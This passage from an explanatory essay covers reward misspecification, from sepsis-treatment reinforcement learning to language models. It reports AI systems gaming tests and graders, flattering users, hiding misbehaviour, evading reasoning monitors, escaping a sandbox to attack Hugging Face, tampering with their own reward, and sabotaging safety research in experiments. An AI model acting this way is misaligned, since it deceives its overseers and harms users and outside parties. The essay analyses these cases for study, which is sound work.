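with $\gamma = 0.99$. Depending on the length of stay, a return of 84.5 means that between about 1% and 8% of patients die. The actual figure in those hospitals was 16.4%. So the estimate implies that better doses of two familiar treatments would prevent at least half of the deaths, which is a reason to look closely at how the researchers made it.

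### Grading a policy that nobody followed

The AI Clinician never treated a patient, so the researchers had to estimate its results from the records of patients whom doctors treated. Their method, importance sampling, gives a large weight to patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's policy and a small weight to the rest.

Very few patients receive the treatment the policy recommends throughout their stay. If a doctor agrees with the policy 70% of the time, and each decision is independent, they will agree on 13 decisions in a row for about 1% of patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a similar sepsis policy and found that, on average, only 25 of their 3,855 test patients had received the treatment it recommended at every step. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps,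 compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

Komorowski and colleagues softened the AI policy so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining 24 actions. This kept every patient in the calculation, but each disagreement with the clinician still made a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would have.

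The patients whose treatment matches the policy can also differ from the rest. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill, receive no drugs, and have a 5% death rate. The other 400 are severely ill, all receive drugs, and have a 40% death rate. Overall, 19% of the doctors' patients die. To grade a policy of never giving drugs, importance sampling can use only the 600 mild cases, so it estimates a death rate of 5%. The policy looks far better than the doctors because no severely ill patient went without drugs, so the estimate leaves out the deaths the policy would have caused among them.

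This happened with the real data. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models that Komorowski and colleagues had built. They argued that the AI Clinician could benefit in the same way by disagreeing with doctors about difficult cases, since deaths in those cases would then count against the doctors but hardly at all against the AI.

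Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that importance sampling judges the no-drug policy by the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI Clinician benefited from this, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. That is a good answer to the charge that it learned to do nothing, but it doesn't show that the few patients given most of the weight were typical.

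Jeter and colleagues also overstated how directly the agent could exploit the estimate. The AI Clinician learned from the simulated patient, and its developers used importance sampling only afterwards. But they then kept whichever of their 500 models had the best lower bound by that estimate, which to some extent favored policies whose estimated value was too high. Testing at other hospitals guards against a lucky result in one dataset, but not against a bias that the method has in every dataset.

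The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations is weaker evidence for the recommendations than it seems. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual doses and those their own policy recommended, and found that mortality was lowest where the gap was smallest. They found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so a policy that recommends small doses will look good because it matches the doses given to less sick patients.

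### A sensible reward and a bad policy

Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With little or no data on what happened without treatment, the algorithm selected options that doctors had rarely or never tried over options with known poor outcomes.

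This fails the test for outer misalignment, although it looks like reward hacking, because the fault lies in the estimate of what the policy would earn. If a hospital actually withheld treatment from its sickest patients, more of them would presumably die, and the policy would earn −100 for each death. The reward function would therefore rank the policy correctly, and a better one wouldn't correct the estimate.

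Researchers can't learn from records what an untried policy would have done, however many patients the records cover. In a screening trial, they try both policies on comparable groups. So Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers who have only records to stay with treatments that doctors often use and to look for small improvements. Komorowski and colleagues followed this advice in part by excluding transitions they had seen fewer than five times. More than 5% of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, but it was rarer in the other 237. Komorowski and colleagues say the system is far from ready to direct treatment and needs testing with real patients first.

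### Blood pressure or survival

Jeter and colleagues objected to the reward itself. Vasopressors raise blood pressure almost at once, but a reward given only at the end does not reflect this effect. When they trained their own version of the model on 5,366 patients, it recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the critics had chosen a single patient and had used a different model and a small part of the data.

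They also defended the reward. Survival is what matters to patients, they wrote, and there is plenty of evidence that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term can make long-term survival worse. Senior doctors often warn junior ones against treating patients just to make the numbers look good. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, give the same warning about machines, because an agent rewarded only for reaching blood-pressure targets might cause lasting harm with excessive doses of vasopressor. (Three of the seven people who wrote the guidelines also worked on the AI Clinician.)

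Komorowski and colleagues chose the right goal, survival, but it is a poor signal to learn from. *medR* (2026) explains that a robust patient may survive bad treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment, so an agent can learn "superstitious" links between actions and outcomes. It proposes rewarding improvements in the patient's condition and using mortality only to judge the resulting policy. A reward based only on the final outcome led to the lowest returns in its sepsis and ventilation tasks, though researchers had to estimate those returns from records too. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) adds that 90-day mortality partly reflects things outside medical care, such as patients' socioeconomic status.

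Many recent systems combine the two kinds of reward. The sepsis reward in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives 15 points for survival, −15 for death and −10 for breaking treatment guidelines. It also gives small rewards at each step for changes in the SOFA score, which measures organ failure, and in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. *medDreamer* (2025) uses the same formula for the step rewards, with weights set by clinicians.

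*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the circulation component of the SOFA score depends on the dose of vasopressor. By the usual scoring, a patient on a high dose gets 4 points for circulation, and one with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets 1. An agent can therefore improve the score by 3 points immediately by stopping the drug, even if the patient is about to collapse. Doctors don't normally withdraw vasopressors to improve the score, so it works well enough as a description of how ill a patient is. With the weights above, stopping the drug would increase the agent's reward by only 0.375, compared with 15 for survival. But that gain is certain and immediate, while the agent has trouble learning the effect on survival.

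The lactate term has a subtler flaw. It is

$$-2\tanh(\text{change in lactate}),$$

which keeps the reward for any one step between −2 and 2, so that the step rewards don't swamp survival. If lactate jumps by 3 units in one step, the agent loses 1.99 points. If it then falls by 1 unit in each of the next three steps, the agent gains 4.57. The patient is back at the starting level, and the agent has earned 2.58 points, about a sixth of the reward for saving a life. Without the cap, the gains and losses would cancel, as they do in the shaping method of Ng and colleagues.

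These loopholes follow from the formulas, but this doesn't show that a trained agent has used them. One way to find out how much a reward matters is to change it and keep everything else fixed. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) does this by training one algorithm separately on four rewards: mortality alone, two rewards built from clinical scores, and one learned from clinical notes.

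### Tumour size against toxicity

Chemotherapy drugs shrink tumours but also poison the patient, so even a perfect prediction of each dose's effects would not settle which dose is best. Yauney and Shah (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Derived Rewards for Chemotherapy and Clinical Trial Dosing*, trained an agent to choose doses in simulated trials of brain-tumour treatments. Its reward depended on both the doses it gave and their results. In the simulations, the agent significantly reduced average tumour diameter while using fewer treatment cycles and lower doses than regimens designed by human experts.

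A simple version of such a reward is the reduction in tumour diameter, in millimetres, minus a penalty $\lambda$ for each full dose. Suppose a half dose shrinks the tumour by 8 mm and a full dose by 10 mm:

| Dose | Shrinkage | Reward, $\lambda=2$ | Reward, $\lambda=8$ | Reward, $\lambda=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 mm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 8 mm | 7 | 4 | −2 |
| Full | 10 mm | 8 | 2 | −10 |

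The full dose is best if $\lambda$ is below 4, the half dose if it is between 4 and 16, and no treatment if it is above 16. The medical facts are the same in every column. A young patient with a curable tumour might reasonably want a low $\lambda$, and someone who hopes for a few comfortable months might want a high one. A reward with a single fixed $\lambda$ would be misaligned with what one of them wants.

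A penalty can also stop an agent from learning to treat at all. *Dynamic Control of Stochastic Evolution* (2019) describes a simulation in which an agent doses a population of cells that can evolve resistance. The designers added a small penalty for each dose to encourage restraint. If an agent was already dosing too little to control the cells, it could keep lowering the dose because each reduction also lowered the penalty. Eventually it gave almost no drug, and the cells multiplied as fast as they could. The reward still favoured effective treatment, but the agent would have had to accept higher penalties for a while to discover it.

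### Cost in place of need

The two remaining examples are prediction programs, not reinforcement learning systems. They learn from labelled data, without a sequence of actions or a reward from an environment. A program like this can still have the wrong objective, even though it doesn't choose treatments.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The goal was to find the people with the greatest health needs, but the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Costs are easy to find in insurance records and generally rise with illness.

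Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally sick white patients. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

If one of two equally ill patients sees specialists and costs \$8,000 a year, and the other can't get appointments and costs \$5,000, a perfect predictor of cost would rank the first higher. More data or a larger model would only bring an imperfect predictor closer to that ranking. To fix the problem, developers have to predict something closer to health, such as the number of active chronic conditions.

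### When the right objective is a poor teacher

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studied programs that look for disease in chest X-rays. Missing a case of pneumonia can kill a patient, while a false alarm is usually an inconvenience. Suppose a hospital considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The obvious approach is to make errors on pneumonia cases count 99 times as much in the loss function during training.

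The researchers compared this method with training on an ordinary, unweighted loss and then applying the 99-to-1 weighting to the finished predictions. They judged both methods by the weighted loss, which was also used to train the first. Averaged over five runs, the first method's loss was 0.805 and the second's was 0.749, about 7% lower.

Their explanation is that the weighting makes careful learning less worthwhile. If the true probability of pneumonia is $q$, the prediction that minimises the weighted loss is

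$$\frac{99\,q}{99\,q+(1-q)}.$$

This comes to 92% for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99.9% for one with a 90% chance. The program should sound the alarm in both cases, so it gains little by learning to tell the two patients apart. An unweighted loss rewards it for learning the difference, and the hospital can decide afterwards how cautious to be.

The weighted loss matches the assumed human objective exactly, so this isn't outer misalignment in the usual sense. The problem is closer to that of using survival as the reward for treating sepsis, where the measure that best describes the goal gives the learner too little information to learn from. The practical effect on X-rays was modest. When the researchers scored final classifications instead of predicted probabilities, the second method did about 6% better for pneumonia, 2% better for a collapsed lung, and no better on average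 for an enlarged heart or for infiltration, a type of shadow on the lung.

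## Observations of language models in testing and use

The researchers who trained programs to read chest X-rays chose the loss function themselves, so they could compare it directly with the hospital's goal. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison for a language model, because developers rarely publish the rewards they train on. Outsiders can only infer those rewards from the model's behavior.

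If a coding model edits the tests meant to check its work, the same trick may have earned a high reward in training, which would mean the training reward was misaligned. Or the evaluation may be at fault, because it calls for the highest possible score and leaves the test files open to editing. Or the model may have learned to satisfy checkers at an earlier stage and kept doing so on a task where nobody rewards it. More than one of these explanations can be true. A loophole in the evaluation makes cheating possible, but it doesn't explain why the model cheats.

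When an outside organisation tests a finished model, the score doesn't change the model. So a model that games such a test isn't, strictly speaking, hacking its reward, although nearly everybody calls it reward hacking.

### Ratings and automatic checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. A pre-trained model first learns to imitate good answers from people or other models. OpenAI then trains it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI also has to choose each signal's weight.

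A reward model, which predicts human ratings, can supply some of the reward signals, but it leaves out whatever the raters couldn't see. Someone rating headache advice can tell at once whether it is clear and polite, but not whether the headache will go away. A reward model can also pick up preferences that no rater would defend.

MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or other mischievous creatures than to similar answers that didn't. The language models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures. OpenAI then used some of their answers to fine-tune newer models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

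Some invented numbers show how quickly this can grow. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a goblin, and a mention adds $\Delta r = 0.3$ to the reward. With the usual penalty on divergence from the starting model, at a weight of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of a goblin by

$$e^{\Delta r/\beta} = e^{3} \approx 20,$$

so goblins turn up in about 17% of answers. If a new model starts by imitating those answers and then trains on the same reward model, the share rises to about 80%. If the developers correct the reward model first, the share stays near 17%, because the corrected reward neither favours goblins nor discourages them.

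The first round is a clear case of outer misalignment, because the reward model favoured the unwanted behaviour. But behaviour can persist after the reward that produced it is gone, so someone who inspected only the reward used to train the newest model might find nothing wrong.

Developers often use automatic checks to train models on programming and mathematics, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* links this approach both to recent gains in reasoning and to tricks such as finding a hidden answer key. One common check is the unit test, which runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. It does not check how the model arrived at the code, whether another programmer could understand it, or what the code does with any other input.

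Unit tests can also reject good work. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. Models had often failed to solve these problems, so the share with flawed tests in the whole set is probably lower.

A training reward with the same fault would make cheating more rewarding relative to honest work. In the earlier example of the coding model, the forbidden shortcut earned 0.4 more on average than an honest repair. If faulty tests rejected half of all correct repairs, that advantage would grow to 0.7.

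### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On 28 April it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

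OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May said that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

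To see how this could happen, suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the signal from user feedback gives them 5 and 9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals:

| Weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.15 | 7.55 | 5.60 |
| 0.30 | 7.10 | 6.20 |
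| 0.45 | 6.65 | 6.80 |

If three separate adjustments each add 0.15 to the weight, any one of them passes a test by itself, and so does any pair, but all three together make flattery the better answer. OpenAI often tests adjustments separately before combining them into one update, and it says that each change in this one had looked beneficial individually. (Some of the real changes concerned memory and fresher data, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

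OpenAI also tried the combined model on a small number of users before the launch, and they seemed to like it. It judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which of two answers users preferred, and how much they used the model. These measures have much the same weakness as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to collect approval was likely to do well on them. The other evaluations generally looked good too, but none of those OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

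This case is the best evidence from a widely used language model that a flawed reward caused bad behaviour. It meets the test for outer misalignment because OpenAI knows what the reward was, its Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, and the company says that the added signal can favour agreeable answers.

The evidence still has gaps. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that the changes "may have played a part". It didn't publish the weights, and it reported no experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. It is also debatable whose goal the reward failed to match, because users who pressed the thumbs-up button got an answer they liked at the time, even if it did them no good later.

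### Cheating despite instructions

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. It covers models including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Buntz describes some of them inspecting the grading program while it was running, or replacing parts of it. On certain tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, the model could see the function that calculated its score, and the rate of cheating reached 100%.

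In a set of METR's results that MIRI reproduces, models cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions and in 95% when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. If the models had cheated because they misunderstood the task, the clearer instructions should have helped. Misunderstanding is a reasonable suspicion because a model that is asked for the fastest possible program, and given the script that measures the time, might take the measured time to be the real goal.

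The increase may be due to chance. With 20 attempts under each wording, for example, it would be the difference between 16 and 19. The request didn't produce a large drop, and this matters more because it makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. This result fits the earlier account of a checker that rewards a forbidden shortcut regardless of the instructions. A model trained with many such checkers would learn that instructions about method don't affect the reward. This is an inference from the behaviour, because METR's figures describe tests and not the rewards the developers used.

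Tests with obvious loopholes are common, so models get many chances to exploit them. A team at Berkeley built an agent to exploit benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Buntz reports that it scored 100% on six of eight major benchmarks, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving a single task. Because the agent was designed to cheat, its scores don't measure how often ordinary models would try.

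In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the flaws behind past incidents into eight recurring patterns and present BenchJack, a system that uses coding agents to search benchmarks for such flaws. They also say that reward hacking emerges spontaneously in the most capable models. If that is right, designers have to secure a benchmark before it is used.

The same advice applies to training, because a training task with verifiable rewards needs the same parts as a benchmark task for a coding agent: a problem, some files to work on and a program that gives a score. If developers build training tasks as carelessly as the people who built those eight benchmarks, their models will earn rewards for exploits, and will have many more attempts at finding them than in a test.

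### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 11-hour or 270-hour horizon

A year later, cheating made one of METR's main measurements almost meaningless. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) obtained three very different answers:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
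|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, though METR's tasks take people a day at most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours would be more than five years of full-time work.

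The estimates differ so much because the model cheated on long tasks, which provide most of the information about a long horizon. Suppose a model attempts a sixteen-hour task ten times, solving it honestly three times, failing twice and cheating five times. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30%, which suggests a horizon below sixteen hours. Counting it as success gives 80%, and discarding those attempts gives 60%, both of which suggest a longer horizon. If the model cheats in all ten attempts, discarding them leaves no data about the task. This happened to METR with several of its most informative long tasks.

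None of the methods is clearly right, because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown whether it can solve the problem. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

METR defines cheating to include exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any public model it had previously tested with the same agent software. METR believes the wording of the task and surrounding prompts can influence the rate.

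All this proves that the tests had loopholes. It is weaker evidence about the training reward. OpenAI gave METR access to the model, its unedited reasoning and answers to a questionnaire, but METR's list of what it received doesn't mention the rewards. METR also says that it was mainly measuring capability, not alignment. (OpenAI had to approve the published report, and METR says that this review didn't change its conclusions.)

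The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave several leading models the same cybersecurity tests and found attempts to cheat in all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5 models mostly searched the internet for solutions and attacked systems that weren't part of the test. Anthropic's Claude models tended to get around the restrictions of the sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to work in. If the tests alone were responsible, the models would probably have cheated in more similar ways. The institute concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape cheating, and that raw capability isn't the only cause.

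A model might learn a style of cheating from parts of training other than the reward, such as the text it imitates or the tools it practises with. The institute's finding therefore narrows the possible causes to training but does not show that a misaligned reward is responsible.

METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid its misbehaviour, and that the incidents OpenAI disclosed included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence. A model that treated its shortcut as allowed would have little reason to hide it, so the concealment counts against the idea that cheating results only from badly written instructions. But a model trained on a lot of attack code might erase its traces because such code usually does.

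METR found some reassurance in how easy the misbehaviour was to see. It thought OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, partly because OpenAI doesn't train against the model's written reasoning and so puts less pressure on it to hide its intentions. METR warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

### The attack on Hugging Face

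In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation scored their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work so it could measure what they could do.

The agents left the controlled environment and broke into the company's systems. According to METR's independent investigation, published that August, about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

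IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, a Chinese news report, gives the usual explanation, which is that the agents wanted the answers to the test. METR's view was slightly different. It thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answer key.

This difference affects the diagnosis. An agent that steals answers may only be taking the easiest route to the result it was asked for, while one that studies the scorer is treating the score itself as worth investigating. We would expect this from a model trained on thousands of automatically scored tasks, because knowing what a checker accepts would often have increased its reward. Of the cases considered so far, studying the scorer looks most like a goal learned in earlier training.

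The agents' behaviour doesn't settle whether the misalignment was outer or inner. To find out, OpenAI would have to check how its training reward scored similar behaviour. Evidence about the agents' motives is also indirect, because it comes from their actions and written reasoning, and the reasoning may leave out part of what drove them.

The evaluation also had faults. Agents asked to exploit weaknesses could reach an outside company, and agents meant to work alone could communicate. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face without any change to the models' goals, so the scale of the damage is better evidence about the containment than about the reward.

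### Differences between developers

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. One of them measures how often a model exploits weaknesses in an objective or its scoring without completing the intended task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Several open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were among the worst.

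Gray Swan's own announcement lists rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for five models from the two leading companies. It doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is unclear which model came first, though a difference of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters.

Different behaviour can also produce the same average rate over 25 scenarios. A model would have a rate of 4% if it cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheated once in every 25 attempts in all of them. The first pattern would suggest that the model learned to use a particular loophole in training, and the second that it has a weak general tendency to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 4.1%, which fits either pattern.

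Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also carries out private evaluations for AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks. It built 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with the chip company Nvidia, but these cover other risks, such as data protection and bias, and Nvidia's models did badly on reward hacking. Gray Swan releases the results under a licence that permits reuse with attribution, so others can examine them.

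A second comparison, published in September, comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. *CheatBench* (2026) tests whether agents violate expectations of honest work in ten categories of task. Its researchers had noticed, in an earlier project on freelance work, that an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering instead of building the model. The rates that IT Brew reports are higher than Gray Swan's:

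| Developer | Gray Swan | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Opus 5.5) | 11% (Opus 5.5) |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% (Grok) |
| Google | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% (Gemini) |

Both tests show a large gap between Anthropic and the other two developers, so Gray Swan's choice of scenarios is unlikely to have created the whole difference. But their results for OpenAI may conflict. OpenAI leads Gray Swan's ranking, while IT Brew names Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 as the second most honest model on CheatBench, with a cheating rate of 39%. If CheatBench covered OpenAI's models, as IT Brew's description implies, they must have cheated at least that often. The two tests may have used different versions of the models.

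*CheatBench* found that the measured rate of cheating depends on the framing of the task, the agent's permission to use tools, the behaviour of the grader and the software that runs the agent. Mantas Mazeika, one of its developers, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. This is more encouraging than METR's results from 2025, perhaps because newer models respond better to such requests. A rate of 11% or 62.8% therefore describes a model's behaviour in a particular set of tests and is not an estimate of how often it cheats in ordinary work.

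Every model in Gray Swan's comparison faced the same benchmark, but the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Loopholes in the scenarios alone can't explain that gap, so the models must respond to them differently. This may be because OpenAI and Anthropic have repaired more of the checkers they use in training. They may also have trained their models specifically not to cheat, which could produce low rates even if many of the original rewards were still flawed.

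Some models may behave better when they recognise a test. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A low rate of detected cheating is less reassuring from such a model than from one that can't tell a test from ordinary use.

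A model that knows it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave well. METR also saw substantial awareness of the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any public model METR had tested in the same way. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less because it recognises tests, it must also have learned to behave well when it recognises one. Gray Swan's rates don't show whether this happened or the model really became more honest, because either would produce a score close to zero.

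## Experiments on what flawed rewards teach a model beyond the task

Suppose the agent that forged death certificates in the town of 1,000 is moved to a school. It may have learned any of three habits, all of which would have earned the same reward in the town. It may have learned only to write "heart failure" on death certificates, which will do no harm at the school because there are no death certificates there. It may have learned to improve whatever number people judge it by, in which case it will alter the exam marks. Or it may have learned to disregard people's interests, in which case it will do harm even where nobody keeps a score.

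Outsiders can't use Gray Swan's rates to distinguish between these possibilities, because they don't know how developers trained the models. Researchers can learn more by training a model on behaviour or rewards they know to be flawed, then testing it and a comparison model on tasks unrelated to the flaw.

In an early experiment of this kind, published in 2024, Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in fairly harmless ways, then gave it a chance to alter its own reward function. The model did so in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in seven. A model trained only to be helpful never tried in 100,000 trials, although at the first model's rate it would have tried about 137 times. The effect was therefore real but small, at roughly one trial in 700.

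### Harmless tricks

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, collected more than a thousand examples of an assistant gaming a metric on short, low-stakes tasks. Each request described a grading method with an obvious weakness. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, give the example of a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful". An assistant can score highly by repeating such phrases, however odd the note becomes.

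Taylor and colleagues trained four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, and two sizes of Qwen3) to imitate the gaming answers. For comparison, they trained other copies on ordinary answers to the same requests. The models trained on the gaming answers also gamed new tasks. Given a choice of graders, they tended to choose the less knowledgeable one, and when asked to write their own reward functions, they wrote generous ones.

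GPT-4.1 went further, fantasising about setting up a dictatorship, encouraging users to poison their husbands and trying to avoid being shut down, although nothing in the examples resembled these behaviours. This spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to other, often worse kinds is called emergent misalignment. The term comes from an earlier experiment in which models trained to write insecure code without warning the user went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice (described in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

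*School of Reward Hacks* shows that a model trained to game its tasks can pick up other habits too. Its models learned by imitation and received no reward, so it doesn't show that a flawed reward would have the same effect. In reinforcement learning, a model learns to repeat its own answers that scored well, which may change its character less than imitating someone else's answers would. Taylor and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say it needs confirmation on more realistic tasks.

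### Faulty programming tasks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) started with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. They told it about several ways to fool the checkers, either in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents (invented articles and papers) that described them. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models and where those exploits worked.

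The model learned the exploits, as expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests unrelated to passing a checker. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning included a plan to appear better aligned than it was. It also cooperated with people who had malicious aims.

In the best-known test, the researchers asked the model to help with safety research by working on a program for detecting reward hacking. In 12% of attempts, it deliberately tried to weaken the work, although no training task had rewarded sabotage. When the researchers prevented the model from exploiting the tasks during training, the misalignment didn't develop.

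The 12% sabotage rate is for a model that had received a list of exploits in advance, in a test that gave it an obvious opportunity for sabotage. It isn't an estimate of how often Anthropic's released models sabotage anything.

Two groups have since repeated the experiment with open-weight models. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used OLMo and GPT-OSS models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. Most of their models learned to exploit the tasks, but the spread to other behaviour was uneven. These are the runs in which a model learned about the exploits from synthetic documents and then used them:

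| Model and run | Average misalignment, six tests | Framing a colleague | Average of the other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| OLMo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| OLMo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| OLMo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

In the colleague test, the model works for a trading firm and learns that its own program will expand if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can invent a violation. Most of the 12.8% average comes from this test, so the average is a poor summary of the first model's behavior. A comparison model trained with the exploits disabled also became slightly more misaligned, which makes the increase for the 7B model less certain than the increase for the 32B model.

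Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and described the available exploits in the prompt. Misalignment rose as the model began to use the exploits. It didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to use them, or in a version of the tasks where they were blocked. These comparisons separate the effect of the exploits from the effect of more training.

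### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues also changed one line of the training prompt to present reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still exploited the tasks more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75 to 90%. Prompts that prohibited reward hacking increased this misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

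*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists several prompt wordings of this kind. The most permissive asks the model to exploit the tasks whenever it can, because this will help the developers understand the tasks. A milder one tells the model that its only goal is to pass the grading script. The least permissive warns that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such exploits.

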